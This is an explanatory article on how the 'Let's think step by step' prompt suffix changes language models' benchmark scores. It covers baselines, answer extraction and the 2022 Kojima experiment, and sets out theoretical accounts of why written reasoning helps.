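# How "Let's think step by step" changes language models' scores on technical questions

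## What the instruction is and what a benchmark score measures

"Let's think step by step" is a short instruction that people add to a question so that a large language model will write out its working before answering. It adds no information about the question. It is the original step-by-step suffix, a general instruction to reason in steps, added without worked examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the phrase in an experiment where one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on a different set of word problems. GPT-4.1 scored 86.81% without the phrase and 86.96% with it.

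Both results can be right, because the studies used different models, different questions and, less obviously, different comparisons. Kojima and colleagues compared the phrase with a prompt that made the model answer immediately, while Khan and colleagues compared it with the same prompt without the phrase. Interpreting such scores requires knowing a little about how a model produces text and how an evaluator turns that text into a percentage.

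### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It predicts the next token from the text so far, adds that token, and uses the extended text to predict another, as Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains in an overview for engineers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write the same thing formally. Given the tokens x₀ to xₙ₋₁, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

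P(xₙ | x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different text on different runs. The process repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches the generation limit, the largest number of tokens it may write for one question.

Everything to the right of the bar matters for the suffix. It includes the prompt and whatever the model has already written. If a model writes "23 − 20 = 3" on its way to an answer, the 3 is part of the input when it predicts the tokens of that answer. If the model has to give the answer first, its only input is the prompt.

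Developers build these models in stages. Pre-training on a large text collection produces a base model, which only continues text. Instruction tuning then changes the model's weights by training it further on requests paired with good responses, so that it responds to a request instead of extending it. A base model that has just answered an exercise may well go on to write another, because that is what often follows in the text it learned from. Kojima and colleagues therefore cut off the output of most of their models at the next "Q:", but not that of the instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3.

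### One problem, five prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The answer is 9.

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved problems, while a few-shot prompt places a few before the question. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. An evaluator can ask for one, or can require direct answering, in which the model answers at once with no written reasoning. The default prompt is the question alone, without either instruction.

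| Prompt | What the evaluator adds to the apples question | What the model tends to write |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, default prompt | Nothing | A bare number or some working, depending on its training |
| Zero-shot, direct answering | "The answer is", or an order to answer immediately | A number |
| Zero-shot, step-by-step suffix | "Let's think step by step." | Working, then a number |
| Few-shot, direct answering | A solved problem about tennis balls that gives only the result, 11 | A number |
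| Few-shot, chain of thought | The same tennis-ball problem with its working, 5 + 6 = 11 | Working, then a number |

Wei and colleagues show a model's output for both few-shot versions. After the example that gave only the result, the model answered 27. After the example that included the working, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 to the remaining 3, and got 9. This is one problem picked for a figure, so it illustrates the terms but isn't evidence about averages.

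The term "suffix" covers two positions of the phrase. Kojima and colleagues used the template "Q: [X]. A: [T]", where [X] is the question and [T] is the phrase, so the phrase begins the answer and the model continues as if it had generated those words. Someone typing into a chat window instead puts the phrase at the end of a message, where it works as a request.

### From question to score

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT*, describe the path from a question to an answer in a notation that needs only small changes here. For each question q with a reference answer a:

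1. A template T wraps the question in a prompt, T(q).
2. The model produces a text y, drawn from its distribution p(y | T(q)).
3. An extractor E reads one answer, E(y), out of that text.
4. A scoring rule checks whether E(y) matches a.

The score is the share of the N questions on which the match succeeds:

Score = (100 / N) × Σᵢ 1[E(yᵢ) = aᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the equality holds and 0 otherwise. If 850 of 1,000 answers match, the score is 85%.

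Extracting a model's answer from its output is difficult because models don't always reply with just "9". They also reply "nine apples", or give a paragraph with the number somewhere inside it. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluation. The same answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models under test. Evaluators mostly work around this with mechanical rules, such as taking the first number after "The answer is", but such a rule can mark a correct answer wrong because the wording was unexpected. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code or the raw outputs, an outsider can hardly tell whether a model failed to solve the problem or failed to give its answer in the expected format.

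The suffix changes T but leaves the questions, reference answers, model weights and extractor the same. The new prompt changes the distribution from which y comes, so the text is usually longer and contains intermediate results. Sprague and colleagues give the example of a problem whose answer is 1854. A direct answer contains only that number. A chain of thought might run "1856 minus 2 equals 1854", and a rule that takes the first number would return 1856. A longer text is also more likely to reach the generation limit before it gives an answer. A score can therefore change because the model solved more problems, or because the extractor extracted its answers more or less accurately.

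A benchmark score measures a model under a particular evaluation protocol, consisting of the prompt, any examples, the sampling settings, the generation limit, the answer extraction method and the scoring rule. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the end of the prompt is one form of elicitation, which means anything an evaluator does to bring out a model's abilities without retraining it.

### The benchmarks

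A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. Six of them matter most for the suffix:

- MultiArith has 600 short arithmetic word problems, each needing several calculations and ending in a number.
- GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, commissioned from human writers. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and evaluators normally use the 1,319 test problems.
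- MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, took its 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and sorted them into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The final answer sits inside a LaTeX box command, which tells the extractor where to look.
- AQuA-RAT contains about 100,000 algebra word problems with five answer options. The usual test set has only 254 of them, so a single question is worth about 0.4 points.
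- MMLU consists of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered largely from practice exams and other free sources.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question.

What a low score means depends on the answer format. Blind guessing scores about 25% on MMLU and 20% on AQuA-RAT, but close to 0% on questions where the model has to supply a number.

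In the original MMLU protocol, the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the prediction, so the model writes no reasoning. To test the suffix on MMLU, an evaluator has to let the model generate text and then extract a letter from it, which changes how the answer is obtained as well as the prompt. Comparing a published score from the original protocol with a new score that uses the suffix therefore mixes at least two changes.

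Changes of this kind can be large even without a request for reasoning. Biderman and colleagues tested a base model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option questions. The model scored 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, but 26.5%, about the same as guessing, when they listed the options in the prompt and compared the letters. They concluded from the model's completions that it was failing to follow the lettered format, so the lower score alone would give a misleading picture of how many answers it knew.

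### The suffix effect needs a baseline

The suffix effect is the score with the suffix minus the score under a stated baseline, in percentage points:

Suffix effect = Score(suffix) − Score(baseline)

A rise from 40% to 50% is an effect of 10 percentage points, or a relative increase of 25%. The statement "the suffix adds 10 points" is incomplete without the baseline, which is the score being subtracted. Two baselines are common, and they can give very different results for the same model.

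One baseline is direct answering. Kojima and colleagues had the model continue from "The answer is", or a close variant that also specified the answer format. This wording made the output easy to read but left no space for working. Sprague and colleagues used instructions such as "immediately generate the answer", and tracked where the answer appeared in the output to check that it came early. The other baseline is the default prompt, where the model may write as much or as little as it likes. Khan and colleagues' comparison uses this baseline, since their two prompts are identical except for the suffix.

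Of two hypothetical models, model A writes out its working whether or not it is prompted to, while model B gives only an answer unless it is prompted for more.

| Invented model | Direct answering | Default prompt | With suffix | Effect against direct answering | Effect against default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 85% | 85% | +30 points | 0 points |
| B | 55% | 55% | 85% | +30 points | +30 points |

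Against direct answering the two models look the same. Against the default prompt, the suffix is worth 30 points to B and nothing to A. The two effects differ by exactly the gap between the baselines:

Score(suffix) − Score(direct) = [Score(suffix) − Score(default)] + [Score(default) − Score(direct)]

For model A, this is 30 = 0 + 30. Written reasoning raises A's score, but A writes it even without the suffix. It would be just as accurate to say that the instruction to answer at once lowered the score by 30 points as to say that the suffix raised it by 30.

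Many instruction-tuned models resemble A. Sprague and colleagues note that developers now build a good deal of step-by-step reasoning into post-training, and that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 reason in steps by default on reasoning problems. Consistent with this, *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that adding the suffix to an unconstrained zero-shot prompt brings only marginal gains for models specialised in reasoning.

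Adding the suffix can also lower a model's score relative to the default prompt. In Khan and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 gained 0.15 points on GSM8K with the suffix, or two questions out of 1,319, but fell from 80.31% to 67.72% on AQuA-RAT, a loss of 32 questions out of 254. Their extractor looks for the earliest acceptable answer in the text, so misread letters may account for some of that loss, but the scores alone are not enough to determine how much.

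The right baseline depends on the question. A researcher testing whether written reasoning improves answers needs to compare the phrase with direct answering, because a model like A reasons under the default prompt even without the phrase. For someone deciding whether to add the phrase, the baseline is the default prompt, since that is what they would otherwise send. Gains measured against direct answering can mislead people when presented as advice on whether to add the phrase.

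## The 2022 experiment that introduced the suffix

"Let's think step by step" had several forerunners. In 2020, users of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, posted dialogues that led the model through mathematics problems one step at a time. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, credited these users and argued that the model could often work through the steps without a person guiding it. Benchmarks usually required the answer in the first token, so the model had only a single pass of computation and could not write out intermediate results. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that this was part of the reason GPT-3 barely beat guessing on some sections of MMLU.

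Reynolds and McDonell proposed adding a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" after the question. Once the reasoning seemed to be finished, a program would stop the model and insert "Thus, the correct answer is", so that the answer appeared in a predictable place. They never scored the phrase on a benchmark, and neither of the two outputs they printed for it gave a correct answer. Given f(x) = x·x and asked for f(f(3)), GPT-3 wrote out steps but arrived at 27 instead of 81. On a verbal analogy question, it wrote a four-step plan and didn't choose an option. The phrase did better than these examples suggest when Kojima and colleagues included it in their table of alternative wordings, scoring 72.2% on MultiArith, against 78.7% for "Let's think step by step".

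Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, mostly used training instead of prompting. They fine-tuned models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad", a marked stretch of text before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model would write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models with a scratchpad solved some nine- and ten-digit sums, and the larger models solved more. Models trained without a scratchpad failed completely on these longer sums.

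Nye and colleagues also tried scratchpads without any training, by putting a few solved examples in the prompt of a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Its score on evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. Its score on predicting what a short Python program returns rose from 11% to 26.5%, but only after they changed the scoring rule. The original rule took the final value from a variable named "output", but the model kept naming it "v0", as the program did. Under that rule, the scratchpad score was roughly zero.

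Wei and colleagues dropped the training and the special notation. They wrote eight word problems with solutions in ordinary English and placed them before each question, which raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often scored lower than when they answered directly. On problems that take a single step, even the large models gained very little or scored lower. All of these comparisons were few-shot, so they left open whether a model needs to see worked solutions.

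### Two prompts for one question

Kojima and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt and ran the model twice on each question. In one of their MultiArith problems, the model has to work out how long Megan's Halloween candy will last if she gets 11 pieces from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day.

1. The first prompt contains the question, followed by "A: Let's think step by step." The model continues from there. It adds 11 and 5 to get 16, then divides the candy into two days of 8 pieces.
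2. The second prompt contains everything so far, including the reasoning that the model has just written, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continues with "2".
3. A program takes the first number in this second continuation and compares it with the reference answer.

In the direct-answering baseline, "The answer (arabic numerals) is" came straight after the question. The model wrote "3 days", so the program read 3 and marked it wrong.

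The second prompt makes the model give a short answer, so the extractor doesn't have to search through the working. Few-shot prompts don't need this extra call because their examples already show the model how to state the final answer.

The rest of the extraction was crude. For multiple-choice questions the program took the first capital letter that matched an option, and for yes-or-no questions it took the first "yes" or "no". On one commonsense question the model's final answer was "A, B, C, D, or E". The program took A, which happened to be correct.

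The generation limit was 128 tokens for most models and 256 for PaLM. This could only put the suffix at a disadvantage, since direct answers are short. In a problem about chocolate bars, the model ran out of tokens while setting up an equation, had to answer before it had finished, and gave $12 instead of $18.

The experiment covered 12 datasets, six of which contain arithmetic word problems. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA test everyday and general knowledge, the first with five-option questions and the second with yes-or-no questions. In Date Understanding the model works out a date from a description, and in Shuffled Objects it tracks who holds what after a series of swaps. The researchers generated the last two datasets themselves. In Last Letters the model joins the last letters of four names, and in Coin Flip it determines whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped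 it or left it alone.

The experiment covered 17 models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters, and used greedy decoding throughout. Most of the results come from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

### What the phrase did in 2022

The largest gains in arithmetic came on problems that need several calculations. Text-davinci-002's score rose by 61 points on MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues found no real difference on SingleEq and AddSub, two sets of easier problems. They expected this because these problems don't need multi-step reasoning. The model's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

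The researchers read samples of the output to find the errors. On CommonsenseQA, the reasoning was often sensible but still led to the wrong option. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model wrote that it would be in a child's room, which is in a house, so it answered "house". The reference answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly. On MultiArith, the model sometimes reached the right result but kept calculating. In one problem, a group of 15 includes 8 children who eat free, and each adult meal costs $5. The model correctly worked out $35 for the seven adults, then added the 8 children to get $43.

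The few-shot comparisons help to separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of examples. All of these scores are for text-davinci-002.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Direct answering, 8 examples | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Suffix, no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| 2 worked examples | 84.8% | 41.3% |
| 8 worked examples | 93.0% | 48.7% |
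| 8 worked examples, each solution starting with the phrase | 92.8% | 51.5% |

Eight examples without reasoning added 16 points on MultiArith, while the phrase alone added 61. Examples with worked reasoning raised the score further, but they had to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues put worked CommonsenseQA problems before MultiArith questions, the model scored only 27.0%. The same examples did much less harm on AQuA-RAT, where the model scored 31.9%, compared with 33.5% with the suffix. AQuA-RAT is multiple choice, like CommonsenseQA, so the examples showed the right kind of answer.

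The advantage of worked examples has since disappeared for stronger models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked a range of instruction-tuned models to reason step by step on GSM8K and MATH, with and without worked examples. Much of the examples' apparent benefit on GSM8K came from an extractor that misread answers given in the format the prompt specified. After they corrected it, recent models such as the larger ones in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series usually did as well or better without examples. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still improved with them, so the 2022 ranking was probably right for the models of its time.

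Kojima and colleagues also tested the suffix on a second family of large models, using PaLM with 540 billion parameters. The suffix raised PaLM's score from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K and from 23.4% to 36.1% on AQuA-RAT. On SVAMP, a set of 1,000 short arithmetic problems, PaLM scored 63.1% with and without the suffix. When they sampled 40 chains of thought per question and took the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, the GSM8K score rose to 70.1%.

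They also counted how PaLM's individual GSM8K answers changed:

| | Right with suffix | Wrong with suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering directly | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Wrong when answering directly | 35.3% | 52.1% |

The net gain of 30.5 points is the difference between 35.3% and 4.8%. With the phrase added, PaLM gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions it had answered correctly without it. The phrase occasionally made PaLM output blank lines until it reached the limit, so some of these errors had nothing to do with reasoning.

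Smaller models gained little. On GSM8K, the suffix raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 2.1% to 2.4% and that of the 62-billion-parameter version from 7.0% to 10.5%. On MultiArith, the five non-Google models with open weights, which had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, all scored 4% or lower with or without it. The suffix didn't help because these models didn't produce usable reasoning. GPT-2 repeated a garbled sentence about someone eating 32 cupcakes until it ran out of tokens, and GPT-J wrote "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and continued past 20 with nothing after the colons.

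Size can't be the whole explanation, though. With the suffix, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's score on MultiArith rose only from 3.3% to 19.0%. The score of text-davinci-001, an early instruction-tuned version, rose from 8.0% to 47.8%, and that of text-davinci-002 reached 78.7%. OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of the tuned versions, but researchers generally assumed that the largest ones were the same size as the original. If so, most of the difference between 19.0% and 78.7% came from training.

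### Changing only the answer phrase

Kojima and colleagues also ran a test that lets readers check their baselines. Their default answer phrases named the expected format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is" or "Among A through E, the answer is". They repeated the experiment with the same model, questions and extraction rules, but used a plain "The answer is" for direct answering and "Therefore, the answer is" after the reasoning.

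For each type of phrase, the table gives the direct-answering score, the score with the suffix and the suffix effect. The last column gives a deliberately harsh estimate of the effect, which is the lower of the two suffix scores minus the higher of the two direct-answering scores.

| Dataset | Phrase naming the format | Plain phrase | Harshest pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 → 78.7 (+61.0) | 22.7 → 79.3 (+56.6) | +56.0 |
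| GSM8K | 10.4 → 40.7 (+30.3) | 12.5 → 40.5 (+28.0) | +28.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | 22.4 → 33.5 (+11.1) | 22.4 → 31.9 (+9.5) | +9.5 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 → 62.1 (+3.3) | 58.7 → 63.7 (+5.0) | +3.3 |
| SingleEq | 74.6 → 78.0 (+3.4) | 78.7 → 78.7 (0.0) | −0.7 |
| AddSub | 72.2 → 69.6 (−2.6) | 77.0 → 74.7 (−2.3) | −7.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 → 64.6 (−4.2) | 72.6 → 64.0 (−8.6) | −8.6 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 → 54.8 (+42.1) | 54.3 → 52.3 (−2.0) | −2.0 |
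| Date Understanding | 49.3 → 67.5 (+18.2) | 33.6 → 61.8 (+28.2) | +12.5 |
| Shuffled Objects | 31.3 → 52.4 (+21.1) | 29.7 → 52.9 (+23.2) | +21.1 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 → 91.4 (+78.6) | 53.8 → 87.8 (+34.0) | +34.0 |
| Last Letters | 0.2 → 57.6 (+57.4) | Not run | +57.4 |

On StrategyQA, removing three words and a pair of brackets raised the baseline from 12.7% to 54.3% and turned the suffix's apparent gain of 42 points into a loss of 2. The low baseline should have looked suspicious, because guessing on yes-or-no questions scores about 50%. A model that answered yes or no every time could hardly score 12.7% without having the right answers and reversing them.

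A much more likely explanation is that most of its outputs contained no "yes" or "no" that the program could find. If the readable answers were about as accurate as those under the plain phrase, about 23% of the outputs were readable (12.7 divided by 54.3). The same calculation for Coin Flip gives 24%. These estimates are rough because the published results don't include a count of unreadable answers.

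Kojima and colleagues wrote that the suffix brought no gains on commonsense tasks, including StrategyQA, which matches the results with the plain phrase. They didn't claim a 42-point gain, but anyone who took only the default scores from their table would wrongly conclude that the suffix had a very large effect.

Coin Flip is different because a real gain remains. The plain phrase raises the baseline to 53.8%, close to guessing, but the model still scores 87.8% with the suffix. So the model tracked the flips much better when it wrote them down, but the gain is closer to 34 points than 79.

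The plain phrase was the worse choice on Date Understanding, where it lowered the baseline from 49.3% to 33.6% and made the suffix look 10 points more useful. The answer options in that set are dates, and because the plain phrase doesn't mention letters, the model may have written out a date that the program couldn't match to an option.

Changing the answer phrase moved scores by up to 5.7 points with the suffix, compared with up to 41.6 points for direct answering. With the suffix, the model has usually stated a conclusion before it reaches the answer phrase, so the wording has less influence. This stability supports a broader claim of the study, that a single prompt works across very different tasks. The default procedure didn't strictly use a single prompt, because the second one varied with the answer format, but the suffix did nearly as well when the second prompt stayed the same.

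The main arithmetic result also remains. Even with the least favorable pairing of answer phrases, the gain is 56 points on MultiArith and 28 on GSM8K. Guessing a number scores close to zero on these sets, so a low score can't reveal an extraction failure as it can on StrategyQA. Changing the phrase is therefore a useful check, and it moved the two baselines by only 5.0 and 2.1 points. The gains on AQuA-RAT, Date Understanding and Shuffled Objects remain too, although the size of the Date Understanding gain depends heavily on the phrase. Last Letters had only one answer phrase, so its 57-point gain hasn't been checked this way.

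Kojima and colleagues listed SVAMP among the tasks where the suffix did substantially better, which is harder to defend because the gain was between 3 and 5 points and PaLM showed none. The small gain on SingleEq disappears with the plain phrase. On CommonsenseQA, "no gain" understates the drop, which was between 4 and 9 points.

Kojima and colleagues didn't test a prompt containing only the question, so their results don't show how often text-davinci-002 would have written out its working in response to one. It's too late to find out because OpenAI shut down that model and the eight other GPT-3 models in the study on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page.

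## Why writing out steps can change the answer

The suffix doesn't change the model's weights or the facts in the question, so most of the gains in 2022 must have come from the text the model wrote between the question and the answer. Researchers have two main explanations for why that text helps. One is about how much work a model can do in sequence before it has to produce a token, and the other is about which facts tend to appear together in its training data.

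### Sequential work in a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. At each token's position, a layer first gathers information from earlier positions, a step called attention, and then transforms it. The last layer's output at the final position gives the probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

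A layer can use results from earlier layers but not from later ones, so a calculation that needs another calculation's result has to happen in a later layer. Every question goes through the same number of layers, so the model can't do more sequential work per token on a hard problem than on an easy one.

The following invented problem takes four steps to solve. A school buys 7 boxes of 8 notebooks, gives away 19 notebooks and sells the rest for $6 each. It adds the money to a fund that already holds $45. How much is in the fund now?

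1. 7 × 8 = 56 notebooks
2. 56 − 19 = 37 notebooks left
3. 37 × 6 = $222
4. 222 + 45 = $267

To answer directly, the model must work out all four results within its layers, each in deeper layers than the one before. Suppose it has 32 layers and each calculation takes 10, though real models don't divide their work this neatly. The model would reach 222 at layer 30 and have too few layers left for the last addition.

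If the model can write out steps, it starts with "7 × 8 = 56". The 56 is now part of the input, so the next calculation can use it from the first layer, with all the layers available. The same happens with 37 and 222. In general, a model with L layers can do at most L layers of work in sequence before it writes its first token. After it has written T tokens, the limit for the next one is L × (T + 1) layers.

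Reynolds and McDonell suspected something like this in 2021. Safety researchers now want to measure the limit, because it affects how much reasoning a model can do without anyone seeing it. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind to measure the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can interpret, such as written reasoning.

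Some problems are less sequential than they look. The model could work out 7 × 8 and 19 × 6 at the same time, then 56 × 6 and 45 − 114, and then add 336 and −69. That takes three rounds instead of four. The number of rounds needed is set by the longest chain in which each result depends on the one before, and a clever method can shorten that chain.

### What the theorems prove

The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input. More precisely, a circuit of fixed depth can solve them using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, with the number of gates growing no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately can't solve any problem outside TC⁰.

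*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies mathematical and decision-making problems, and shows that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably can't solve without one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes.

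| Steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything that a finite-state machine can solve, and at most what memory proportional to n allows |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which log n steps would help. Their results follow from a pair of bounds:

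TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

If a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve a problem in t(n) steps, where n is the length of the input, then some transformer can solve it by writing about t(n) tokens. A transformer that writes t(n) tokens can solve only problems that need no more memory than about the length of the text it writes.

The left side holds for a slightly idealised transformer. Its attention averages equally over the positions it selects and gives no weight to the others, no position can attend to itself, and the normalisation inside each layer is more flexible than usual. Both sides allow numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the text length. The claim that written steps add power also depends on standard conjectures, such as TC⁰ not containing all of P.

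In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed instead that each number has a fixed number of bits and is rounded after every addition. This is closer to how real models run. Without written steps, such transformers can't even tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, they can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can solve. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. The model looks up which gate comes next, uses attention to fetch that gate's two inputs from the earlier text, and writes the result.

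Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch. In one task, the model had to combine a long series of reorderings of five items, much like following a shell game. Models that wrote out steps solved the task, while accuracy without steps mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing.

The models with written steps also saw every intermediate result in training, and this extra information could explain their advantage. To check, Li and colleagues trained a third group to predict the intermediate results without receiving them as input. This group still failed on the reorderings. It did well on adding numbers modulo 7, at least for inputs of moderate length, as the theory predicts for a problem that a model can solve in parallel. The comparison supports the sequential explanation. However, Li and colleagues gave the models the correct earlier steps when testing each next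 step, so they didn't measure how well the models write a full solution on their own.

### Why a theorem can't predict a score

These theorems apply to inputs that grow without limit, while a GSM8K problem takes at most eight steps. A model with dozens of layers may be able to solve many such problems without writing out steps. The theorems also concern solving every case of a problem correctly. A benchmark score is an average, and a model can answer many questions correctly from memory or by recognising a pattern.

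The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. GPT-2 is also a transformer, yet it produced no usable reasoning when the suffix was added. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the weights already contain the whole circuit, so the calculations are set in advance. A model given a word problem has to work out which calculations are needed before its extra steps are useful.

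The model also has to get the steps right. If each step is correct 98% of the time and errors are independent, a four-step solution is correct about 92% of the time and a 20-step solution about 67%. So the theorems explain why written steps could help a model, but how much the steps help depends on what the model has learned.

### Facts that rarely appear together

Sequential depth is a less convincing explanation for a question such as "What is the climate of France's capital?", because its two steps should fit easily into a large model. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses this question to illustrate a statistical explanation. Wikipedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and the page on Paris describes its climate, but a page about a country rarely describes its capital's climate. A model trained on such pages learns each link well but gets little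 practice in going directly from a country to its capital's climate. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" lets the model use the two links it has learned.

In probability terms, the model wants to know C given A, but has mostly seen A with B and B with C. If A affects C only through B, then:

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Suppose that A, B and C are each 0 or 1, with both values equally common, and that B matches A 90% of the time and C matches B 90% of the time. If A is 1, the probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A learner that has never seen A and C together may answer 0.5, but it can reach 0.82 if it first works out the probabilities for B.

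Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of variables. They assumed an ideal learner that sees only neighbouring pairs and is pulled towards uniform guesses wherever it has no data. For any two variables that aren't neighbours, the learner's estimate is closer to the truth when it works through the variables in between than when it estimates directly.

They then tested the idea on a small version of GPT-2 with 10 layers, which they trained from scratch on artificial data:

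1. They generated networks of 100 variables, each 0 or 1, in which some variables influenced others. They kept 10 networks with strong links between variables that weren't neighbours.
2. For each network, they produced a million training samples. A sample listed the values of only a small neighbourhood of connected variables, such as "X42=1".
3. They held out 25 pairs of related variables, so that the model never saw the two members of a pair in the same sample.
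4. They gave the trained model the value of one member and compared its probabilities for the other with the true ones. The model either answered directly or first generated values for other variables.

The model's estimates were much more accurate when it generated intermediate variables. It did about as well choosing these variables itself as it did when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables didn't help. Direct answers were already almost perfect for related pairs of variables that had appeared together in training.

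The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the training data. When the samples showed nearly all the variables at once, direct answers were about as good as answers with steps. When the neighbourhoods came from a different network, so that the variables in a sample had little to do with each other, the model didn't learn reliable links to chain together. These two controls are the best evidence for the explanation, because the researchers changed only the data and kept the model's architecture the same.

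In this experiment, Prystawski and colleagues averaged the probabilities from 10 chains, which makes written steps look better than they would on a benchmark. The error was high when they used only a few chains, and a person who adds "Let's think step by step" to a question usually gets one. The networks are also much simpler than language, and the researchers chose them for their strong links.

StrategyQA seems like a good real-world test because many of its questions combine facts from different subjects. In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" didn't raise text-davinci-002's score on it when used with the plain answer phrase. The model may have recalled wrong facts in its steps, which would fit the explanation, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm that.

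### Tokens without content

Both explanations depend on the content of the steps, but longer text also gives the model more positions at which to compute, whatever the text contains. To test whether this extra computation helps on its own, researchers replace the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues had models write dots instead of reasoning steps and found that this was no better than answering directly. Li and colleagues explain this with the sequential account, in which written steps help by carrying a result from the model's last layer back to its first. A row of dots can't do this because it is the same whatever the model has computed. It allows more computation in parallel but doesn't let the model do more steps in sequence. Later tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also found no benefit from filler.

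Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task where the extra width would be enough. In their 3SUM task, the model must determine whether a list of short digit strings contains three whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do. The model can check all the pairs at the same time, one at each dot, and then look for a third string that works with one of the pairs.

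Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 strings, it was 100% accurate with dots and 66% accurate without them. The lower score is close to guessing on this task, even though the models without dots had five times as many training steps. The model needed special training to use the dots, with half of its examples spelling out the pair sums in a form it could compute in parallel. When they trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on slightly longer lists. When the written examples instead contained reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones, dots didn't help in eight of nine runs.

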